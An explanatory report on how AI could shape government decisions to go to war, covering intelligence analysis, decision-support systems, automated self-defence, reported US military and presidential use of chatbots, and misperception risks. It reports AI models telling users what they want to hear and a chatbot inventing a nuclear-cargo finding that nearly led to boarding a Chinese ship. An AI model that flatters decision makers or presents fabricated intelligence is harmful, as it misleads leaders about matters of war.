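# Could AI Shape Decisions to Go to War? Expert and Public Views of the Risks and Opportunities

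## What does it mean for AI to shape a decision to go to war?

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin armed conflict, as distinct from how it fights once at war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that imitates parts of intelligent human behaviour. Most of the systems relevant here use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify or predict new cases. Some are large language models ("models" for short), which are trained on large amounts of text and then answer questions and carry out tasks in words. AI shapes a decision to go to war when it changes what a government believes about a threat, which options its leaders consider, or whether a person makes the decision at all.

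Most of the debate about military AI concerns how a war is fought once somebody has chosen to fight it. It covers autonomous weapons and programs that recommend bombing targets, such as those Israel has used in Gaza. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, want scholars to turn "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". Toni Erskine is a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller directs the international security programme at Harvard's Belfer Center.

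### Starting a war and fighting one

International humanitarian law governs how a war is fought, including which targets a commander may attack, while the United Nations Charter governs whether a state may go to war. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force, with exceptions for self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51) and for action to maintain or restore international peace (Article 42). Leaders also weigh things that no treaty mentions. Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, lists damage to the state's reputation, public mood, the reactions of allies and others, and expected losses.

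*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, by the legal scholars Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), sets out what a government must determine before it can claim self-defence: whether an attack is under way or about to come, who is behind it, whether anything short of force would stop it and, if not, how much force is proportionate. Many states and scholars accept that a state may act before it is hit. But the classic test, which the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in 1842, requires the need to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", so a leader who meets it has hardly any time to think.

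Officers make battlefield choices repeatedly during a campaign, under standing rules, but the decision to start a war falls to a head of government and a few ministers, officials and commanders, who meet in secret. They have imperfect knowledge of the adversary's forces and know even less about its intentions, and the adversary may be trying to mislead them. The decision to use nuclear weapons can rest with one person. In the United States, only the president has the authority to order their use.

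The boundary between deciding to go to war and deciding how to fight one can blur. When a war widens to a new country or a new class of weapon, leaders face much the same questions as when it began. A seemingly tactical choice, such as a captain's order to fire on an approaching drone, can also start a war by itself.

### Three routes

AI can already influence these decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis. Agencies use machine learning to interpret intercepted messages, identify people of interest and anticipate major events. Deeks and colleagues say this work is several steps removed from national leaders, but that intelligence analysis weighs heavily in decisions to use force.

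Decision-support systems would bring software closer to the decision by giving predictions, assessments or recommendations to the people who make it. A government that fears an attack might use one to estimate the damage it would suffer if it waited and the attack was real, the damage it would do by striking an adversary that was never going to attack, and the damage that adversary would inflict in reply. Another system might simulate thousands of possible exchanges, or advise that hitting a command centre would stop an attack sooner than hitting a missile site. Unlike intelligence analysis, this work involves evaluating the choice itself as well as the facts behind it, though one model could do both jobs.

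The remaining route is delegation. In automated self-defence, a system is allowed to detect and respond to an attack without waiting for a human decision. Some armed forces already run fixed systems of this kind, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Deeks and colleagues consider broader systems that could hit back at the attacker, mainly in response to a cyber attack. The software would have to classify the intrusion as an armed attack or something less, choose a response, and keep that response within legal limits, all faster than a person could read the alert. If two states both run such software, they may be in an armed conflict before either government knows it. The same could happen between air defences or unmanned undersea vehicles.

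Erskine and Miller call decision support and automated self-defence the direct routes, and think states will inevitably take them. Besides changing how a government decides, as the three routes do, AI can change the situation it faces. For instance, AI can alter the military balance that leaders are weighing by making hidden missiles easier to find.

### A blockade, from sensor to leader

A hypothetical crisis illustrates how AI could shape a decision to go to war. Orsia, a large coastal state, claims a nearby island, declares the waters around it closed, and has its coastguard turn back two tankers. Belmar, a country across the sea, has promised to defend the island. Belmar's leader can protest, send warships to escort merchant vessels, or attack the blockading fleet. The right choice depends largely on whether Orsia wants concessions or is about to invade.

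Belmar's satellites and listening posts collect far more than its staff can examine. Software ranks the images, and those near the top show fuel trucks beside missile launchers and three empty submarine berths. At this stage, the software could change what people look at. An analyst may see the trucks hours sooner than she otherwise would, but she may never open the image of Orsian troops going home on leave, which is ranked four-hundredth.

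The analyst has to work out what the trucks mean. She could use an AI model to translate the intercepts, compare this week's activity with Orsia's past exercises and draft the assessment. The draft may put the probability of an attack at 70 per cent, where she would have written that an attack "cannot be excluded". Her superiors will find it easier to pass on that figure than the reasons for it.

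An adviser then turns assessments into options. A decision-support system could simulate escorts, a cyber operation against Orsia's ports and a strike on the fleet, along with Orsia's likely response to each. It might find an option nobody had considered, or omit one, such as a quiet call to Orsia's foreign minister, because no one had built it into the simulation. Erskine and Miller observe that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which are often rivals, and think each will probably develop its own tools, so a president could receive competing machine assessments. In Belmar, the navy's system might produce an estimate of 70 per cent and the foreign intelligence service's system an estimate of 30 per cent.

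The leader sits down with five people at midnight and reads two pages. Software has affected which images the analyst saw, the estimate of Orsia's intentions and the list of options, though it hasn't decided anything. The leader may have no way to find out how it affected them. She could also bypass the analyst and the adviser by asking a model a question herself.

Meanwhile, the escorts have sailed as a precaution, with underwater drones that are allowed to return fire. An Orsian drone closes on one of them. If shots follow within seconds, the war will have begun while the people at the midnight meeting are still debating whether to start it.

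### How a crisis goes wrong

Misperception is a wrong belief about an adversary's intentions, capabilities or actions. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, also includes miscalculated consequences and misjudgements about how others will react to one's own policies. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, lists several paths from misperception to war, including military overconfidence, spirals of hostility, pre-emptive strikes and failure to prepare for a war that is coming. Belmar can therefore err by mistaking a bluff for a planned invasion or by dismissing a real one as a bluff. Jervis allows that war can occur even between states that see each other accurately.

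A conflict can also grow through inadvertent escalation, when one side does not foresee how the other will interpret its actions. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that this would bring China into the war. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would intervene, but they did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China entered the war, which went on for more than two further years. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because a threat works on someone who knows there is a choice to make. In the blockade, Belmar's escorts could have the same effect if Belmar means them to protect trade but Orsia takes them for the first wave of an attack.

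Strategists often picture such steps as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of actions in a crisis, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known version in 1965, with 44 rungs, more than half of them involving some use of nuclear weapons. *Prospect* magazine describes the lowest three as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, and the *Georgetown Security Studies Review* lists the highest as "spasm or insensate war". A ladder lets people compare actions, but it also suggests that both sides rank those actions the same way, which may not be true. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

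Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The idea owes most to Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a nuclear strategist. Acton (2013) explains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that Schelling saw how the fear of a first strike can itself push a state into striking first. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Belmar loses 100 if Orsia strikes first, 60 if Belmar does, and nothing if both hold back. If *p* is the probability that Orsia is about to attack, waiting carries an expected loss of 100 × *p*, so striking first has the lower expected loss once *p* passes 0.6. Orsia can make the same calculation about Belmar, so each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one. With these losses, Belmar would do better to attack if it accepts the navy's estimate of 70 per cent, and to wait if it accepts the intelligence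 service's 30 per cent. Acton uses the term only for nuclear weapons, and stresses that Schelling never thought this fear was the only cause of nuclear war, or even necessarily the main one.

Official promises about AI also often refer to a human *in* the loop, meaning that no action follows until a person authorises it. Erskine and Miller distinguish this from a human *on* the loop, who watches a system act and can stop it, and a human *out of* the loop, who starts the system and then takes no part. Belmar's leader is in the loop at midnight. An officer with a stop button for the drones is on the loop, but is out of it once the drones lose radio contact. Keeping a human in the loop determines who must give the order, but not how much of what that person knows came from a machine.

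### The Erskine and Miller programme

Much of the scholarship on these questions comes from a project led by Erskine, who convened its workshops with Miller. According to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), the Australian Department of Defence funded the project from 2022 to 2025, and participants tried out their recommendations on senior Australian officials. The project produced two special issues of academic journals. Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) introduced the first, which has thirteen articles. The second, which has fourteen, began to appear in 2025, and its introduction followed in January 2026. The contributors, who include lawyers, engineers, philosophers and political scientists, each had to identify a risk or an opportunity and ask what a government could do about it.

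Erskine and Miller group the problems into four "complications". The first is the displacement of human judgement. A state that tries to gauge whether its adversary will fight assumes that people on the other side are deliberating, with human fears, restraint and habits of signalling, all of which software lacks. Orsia may see a message in a Belmarian drone's movement that no one in Belmar intended. Deterrence could suffer, because it depends on each side reading the other's threats correctly.

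The next complication is human reliance on machines. People may defer to a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also gradually lose expertise they no longer exercise, including moral judgement. A related issue is how far officials and officers trust such systems, why they do, and whether they should.

Opacity and legitimacy are a complication because citizens and other governments expect a state to justify going to war. Britain, for example, held a long public inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. People often cannot follow how a machine-learning system reached its output, so a government that relied on one might be unable to explain its decision, or even fully understand it. At an inquiry into the blockade, Belmar's leader could cite the figure of 70 per cent but might be unable to give the reasoning behind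 it.

Change within institutions, the last of the four, concerns whole organisations and their chains of command. The 2024 version was a prediction that AI would worsen the known failings of large bureaucracies. Erskine now leaves open whether it will degrade or enhance their decision-making. Some of these changes would need no formal reorganisation. For example, if Belmar's leader regularly puts her questions straight to a model, the analyst and the adviser keep their posts but may no longer be in the room to object.

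## How close is AI to these decisions today?

By late 2026, American military planners and intelligence analysts were using language models in their daily work. A president also reportedly asked a chatbot how Venezuelans would react to a raid on their country, a few weeks before he ordered it. No government has said that it uses AI to advise it on whether to go to war. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, and nearly all of it concerns the United States.

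### Planning the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military, combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified intelligence to help commanders find and rank targets. It includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir began offering to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

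The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven and Claude produced hundreds of potential targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance while officers were still preparing for a possible strike. The *Post* cited two people familiar with the process. If they are right, the US military was using AI before the war began, and perhaps before President Donald Trump had decided to start it, but to work out what to hit rather than whether to attack.

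Other uses are harder to classify. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". As The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) complains, nobody has disclosed what those phrases mean in practice, and nobody is required to. An intelligence assessment could cover whether Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, which would bear on the decision to go to war, or where Iran kept a particular radar, which would bear only on how to fight.

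The strongest on-the-record evidence concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a sworn statement made in June 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley wrote that Grok had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He also listed planning, report writing and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", which means testing a plan by looking at it from the enemy's side. Although the statement was sworn, Stanley was helping to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed it. Most of the uses he describes involve carrying out military operations. The red-teaming could affect what commanders believe about an adversary, though he does not say whether any of it reached the White House.

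Target planning may still have influenced the decision indirectly, by making the war look easier to win. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues something similar in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). He says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they do not assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting in late November. This is Feldstein's interpretation, and he does not describe what anyone told Trump before the war.

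### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest known case of AI output nearly causing a use of force came in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes how it unfolded. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

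This went beyond execution because China was not a party to the war. Boarding the ship would have meant using force against another nuclear-armed state over a false belief about its cargo. AI affected the decision indirectly, through intelligence analysis. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format, and the format gave them little reason to ask how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

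CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish which chatbot the analyst used or what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded only with a furious protest.

One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in American intelligence, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials also said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster and that no single set of rules governs how they use AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a plan to give advanced AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, at every level of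 classification.

### Predicting attacks, and nuclear weapons

Some developers have tried to build the tool Belmar's leader would have wanted during the blockade, one that estimates whether an adversary is about to attack. Erskine and Miller mention two reported tests, one by Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and one by Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces to predict Taliban attacks. Those forces were already at war, so the Taliban forecasts could help them defend themselves but had little to do with starting a conflict. A warning that one state was about to invade another would bear directly on a decision to use force. But Erskine and Miller give these tests a single sentence and do not say that any leader acted on a forecast.

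There is even less public evidence about AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller say that nuclear-armed states are already integrating AI into their nuclear postures, but they do not describe a specific system that now helps with warning or planning. They find very little support anywhere for letting software decide to use nuclear weapons, and several governments have pledged to leave that decision to humans. They expect AI to influence the decision through intelligence analysis and decision support instead, which could leave a president relying on machine output that she could neither understand nor check. That is a reasonable worry about the next few years, but no public evidence shows that it is happening now.

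### A president and a chatbot

The most direct evidence from the top of government is an article that *TIME* magazine published on 1 October 2026. It reported that Trump spent hours questioning Grok about his presidency and legacy at a private Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told *TIME* that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

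The account of the meeting comes from one anonymous official who was present. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) also notes that *TIME* printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Even if the account is accurate, the headline of Tomazin's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (2026) goes too far, because nothing in the story suggests that Grok recommended the raid. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and a human analyst could easily have told him that Maduro was unpopular.

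Still, Trump's question was directly about the decision to use force. He asked Grok what would follow weeks before he acted, in a room with the owner of the company that made it. The answer was also incomplete in an important way, because crowds may cheer the fall of a dictator without knowing who will replace him. Tomazin notes that Venezuelans had still not had free elections nine months later. She adds that the operation's success emboldened Trump to attack Iran. If he gave Grok some of the credit for Venezuela, he may trust it more next time, even though that forecast was easy.

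Comparable accounts of leaders in China, Russia, Britain or Israel are hard to find. The best-documented Israeli systems recommend targets, and the one well-sourced case from Iran's side also involved targeting. Anthropic disclosed, and CBS News reported in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target American naval forces. The lack of comparable accounts is weak evidence that other governments are holding back. Much of the American evidence came out more or less by accident, through a lawsuit over gas turbines, a contract dispute, and officials who talked to reporters. Similar disclosures are much less likely in Beijing or Moscow.

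### What the Anthropic dispute shows about suppliers

The contract dispute was between the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic, which refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. The military kept using Claude in the war. One person familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the tool until it had a replacement.

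In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a California court struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In late September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The same day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that his department no longer used Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

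A supplier can therefore refuse some military work, but one refusal did little to slow the military down. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network as the war began. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists agreements covering Grok in February and technology from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Anthropic and the Pentagon are not known to have argued over any restriction on advising leaders about whether to start a war.

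Suppliers have a less visible influence through how they train their models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The same is true of other companies that train and maintain models for the Pentagon, including those that accept all of its terms.

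### Is direct use "imminent and inevitable"?

Erskine and Miller argued in January 2026 that direct use is "imminent and inevitable" because AI has spread through many other fields, states feel they must keep up with their rivals, and technology companies want to sell it. They conceded in the same article that their proposal "remains speculative".

Courts, hospitals and airlines use AI, but they handle thousands of similar cases and can check the results, while a cabinet may decide on war once in a decade. That is a serious problem for anyone building a specialized tool to advise on war, but much less of one for a leader who opens a general chatbot and asks it questions. Trump's session with Grok suggests that AI may enter these decisions as it entered ordinary office work, through people who already like using it.

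The Pentagon is hurrying in large part because American officials fear falling behind China. Such rivalry gives states an obvious reason to want faster targeting and better intelligence, but the advantage of having software advise on whether to fight at all is less clear. Rivalry also does not make every use of AI unavoidable, since governments under the same competitive pressure have declined to automate nuclear decisions.

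There is clear evidence of the commercial motive. Palantir promised that Claude would help officials "in their decision-making processes". Scale AI, another contractor, advertised a version of Meta's Llama model to strategic planners for "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". OpenAI dropped earlier limits on military work in 2024, and Google did the same in 2025. Sales material shows only what companies want a cabinet to buy, but the Anthropic dispute is further evidence of the motive, because other suppliers were ready to step in when Anthropic objected.

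The prediction is hard to test because a cabinet that used such a system would probably keep it secret. Resistance inside institutions might slow adoption, though recent American evidence mostly suggests otherwise. The Jerusalem Post's *America’s algorithmic edge in Operation Epic Fury*, an opinion article, says that war planners reportedly resisted an immediate end to their use of Claude. Senior advisers might behave differently, because a general or foreign minister whose influence depends on advising the leader has a good reason to keep a machine out of that role.

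Leaders who ignore analysis pose a bigger problem for the claim. American officials dismissed the risk of Chinese intervention in Korea, and a better forecast would have helped them only if they had believed it. A president who has made up his mind can dismiss a model's warning just as easily, or rephrase the question until he likes the answer. Leaders could therefore consult AI before every future decision to go to war, and it might change very few of those decisions.

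A leader has probably asked a chatbot about the consequences of an attack at least once, which would count as direct use under a broad definition. Using a formal system to advise a cabinet on war would be a much bigger step. No public evidence shows that any state has done this, and it is safer to call it likely than inevitable. For now, informal use may be more dangerous, because a leader can consult a chatbot without anyone testing it or keeping a record of its answers.

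## Could AI lead a government to misread an adversary?

The false report about the Chinese ship is the only public case in which a chatbot's error nearly led one state to use force against another. Most of the argument about AI and misperception therefore rests on simple probability, incidents from before modern AI, and exercises. These suggest several ways AI could mislead a government about an adversary, including some in which every fact the AI supplied would be true.

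### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system monitors an adversary for signs of a surprise attack. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days. Even with that accuracy, when the alarm goes off, the chance of an attack is only about 1 per cent.

Suppose a warning system runs for ten million days, and attacks come on 100 of them, or about once every 270 years. The system catches 99 of the attacks, but it also gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other days. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, or about one every three years. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms are real.

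A leader who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily think an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack. With the made-up losses from the blockade, Belmar did better to strike first once that chance passed 60 per cent, so a leader who made this mistake would see a clear case for war when waiting was clearly better.

A second system with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first system's. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so two alarms would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. But if both systems use the same satellite data, whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second. The chance of attack after two alarms is only 1.1 per cent if the second system repeats nine in ten of the false alarms, and 9 per cent if it repeats one in ten.

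Reports that look separate can share a source. In June 2025, anonymous accounts on X misread flight-tracking data as evidence that China was sending military cargo planes to Iran. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* traces how some major media outlets picked up the claim and several chatbots then repeated it. An analyst who checked the claim against a newspaper and two chatbots could have counted three confirmations that all rested on the same mistake.

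### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. If he had decided otherwise, Soviet leaders would have had grounds to launch their own weapons, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of Erin Dumbacher's analysis for *Foreign Affairs*.

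Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any of them. The five reported launches were little better evidence of an attack than one would have been, because they all came from the same satellites, while the radar provided an independent check.

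Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of the same analysis, says AI interpreting early-warning data could report an attack that isn't happening and put American officials in Petrov's position. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so their leaders would have minutes to decide. American law does not require the president to consult anyone before ordering a launch.

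A language model could make such an alarm harder to dismiss. Petrov noticed that his warning made little sense. If he could have asked a model why the Americans would launch only five missiles, it might have produced a plausible answer, such as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger strike.

### Invented and planted evidence

Erskine and Miller argue that language models always make things up, not just sometimes, as people often say. Their reason is that a model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, and the result sometimes matches reality. This is a fair warning against treating fluent text as considered judgement, but it doesn't show how often the text is wrong, which an intelligence agency needs to know.

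Readers often cannot tell when an AI's answer is wrong. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* describes an experiment in which non-specialists failed to distinguish a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Few of the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship would have been specialists in nuclear components.

An adversary can also plant false information. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, says an adversary could use AI to expose decision makers to disinformation (Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake, or realistic AI-made video, showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Another in 2023 persuaded some people that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Neither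 is known to have fooled a government, and governments have other ways to find out whether Russia is mobilising.

Asking a chatbot whether a video is real may not help. In June 2025, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok switched between denying and confirming the damage, sometimes within the same minute, and variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Models have improved since then, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact still found 39 major errors in the first five months of a test that began in February 2026. In some, models wrongly attributed pictures or footage to Iran or Israel.

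Leaders also spread fakes. In August 2026 Trump shared an AI-generated video of an American attack on Kharg Island, a hub for Iran's oil exports, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026). Iran could quickly establish that nobody had bombed the island, but it would have had more trouble working out whether the video was a joke, a threat or a hint of something already planned.

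A government can also deceive an adversary without using video. If Orsia learned that Belmar's software ranks images of fuel trucks beside missile launchers highly, it could park empty trucks next to launchers it didn't plan to use, or keep trucks away from the ones it did. Armies used dummy tanks long before AI, but a trick that works on Belmar's software would work every time until someone in Belmar noticed.

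### Few wars to learn from

The calculation about alarms assumed that the system's error rates were known, but in practice nobody could measure them well. If a system detected all 20 of the past surprise attacks it was tested on, its true detection rate could still be about 86 per cent, so the result would not support a claim of 99 per cent. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so there are no past cases of one to test a system on.

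Language models are hard to test on past crises because their training text includes history books that tell how those crises ended. A model that "predicts" the attack on Pearl Harbor may be recalling it. Developers can invent crises instead, but a system trained on invented crises learns its designers' beliefs about the adversary, which may be wrong.

Peacetime data are plentiful, since they cover thousands of days on which Orsia did not attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. A system trained on peacetime data learns what normal activity looks like, but very little activity in a crisis is normal. A state that fears an attack disperses its missiles, calls up reservists and sends its submarines to sea, which is also what a state preparing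 to attack would do.

This can change how strongly an alarm indicates an attack. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of attack on a given day rises to 1 in 100. If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 per cent, a single alarm means a 91 per cent chance of attack. If the adversary's defensive preparations raise the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 17 per cent. Under the made-up losses used earlier, Belmar should strike in the first case and wait in the second, but it would have no good way of knowing which case it was in.

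A system can also learn to ignore signs of a real attack. Egypt held so many exercises before October 1973 that Israeli intelligence mistook its preparations for war for another exercise. Software trained on the same record could well have classified them the same way.

### Answers that echo the question

Language models tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that match what they already think. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. There is no public evidence that this tendency to agree has distorted a decision to use force. Grok's answer to Trump about Venezuela was largely correct, so it is weak evidence about flattery.

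A leader may treat an AI model's agreement as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose Belmar's leader puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and tells a model that she fears one. If the model agrees with such fears 95 per cent of the time when they are justified and 90 per cent of the time when they are not, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 31 per cent. She will probably raise it much more, especially if the model explains its answer in four persuasive paragraphs.

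A leader can consult a chatbot alone, with no advisers present to contradict any flattery. Rulers have always had human flatterers, but other advisers can contradict them in meetings.

### A simulated blockade of Taiwan

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, explored some of these problems in an exercise. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan that they discussed with technology and regional experts. They do not name the experts or say how many there were.

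In the scenario, the experts had intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and taken the human out of the loop, as a state might do to prove it was committed to escalating. They then found it very hard to interpret China's intentions, because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think American officials would tend to treat an aggressive move by an adversary's AI system as deliberate, even though it could also be a malfunction. They draw on Jervis's older argument that people see other states' actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. They also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. An adversary's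 use of AI could therefore lead a government to misread it, even if that government uses no AI itself.

The scenario also included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials recognised it as fake, they might still face a furious Congress and public, and a correction might come too late to calm either.

The exercise suggested that AI could either reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on one view and stop questioning it. AI could challenge the group's assumptions and suggest options nobody had raised, but it could also discourage people from speaking up. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either. Yet when the organisers offered a hypothetical AI assistant, the participants treated it as one more voice in the discussion.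 They immediately asked how it worked and wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room.

The exercise was a discussion, and no second group worked through the same crisis without AI. It is useful for identifying ways AI might lead a government to misread an adversary, but it cannot show how common or how strong these effects are. Experts at a workshop also have more time to question an AI system than ministers would during a real blockade.

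### Too many answers

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect each agency's system to reflect the assumptions of the people who built it, and they expect the best-funded agencies to build the best systems. If the Department of Defense owned the most powerful system, military views could carry more weight in a crisis. Different parts of the American government already use different AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

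In Belmar, the navy's system put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent and the intelligence service's system put it at 30. The leader cannot combine these figures sensibly unless somebody can tell her what went into them, and averaging them to get 50 could be badly wrong. Suppose both systems started from a 10 per cent chance. If they then examined entirely separate evidence, each set of evidence raised the estimate, and the two sets combined would support a figure of 90 per cent. If they examined the *same* evidence, at least one system misjudged it, and averaging does not reveal which.

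Disagreement between agencies' AI tools is at least a sign that something is uncertain. It may be more dangerous if several agencies buy tools built on one company's model, because the tools could then all give the same wrong answer.

Tracking more warning signs also produces more false alarms. If Belmar's software tracks 100 separate signs of attack, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day and independent of the rest, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 10 per cent of quiet days. With 1,000 signs, the figure is 63 per cent. People who receive that many alarms learn to ignore them, including real ones. Chivvis and Kavanagh found that AI could also slow decisions in a crisis because officials must spend time checking and weighing the extra material it produces.

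### When the information is accurate

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can worsen known weaknesses in human judgement even when its output is correct. Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk. One weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a leader can read "two million dead" without much more distress than "100,000 dead". Another is that people can focus on an immediate aim, such as saving troops, and neglect remote consequences, such as famine.

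The main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner with no further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million.

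When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using *some* nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Everyone had explicit casualty estimates throughout.

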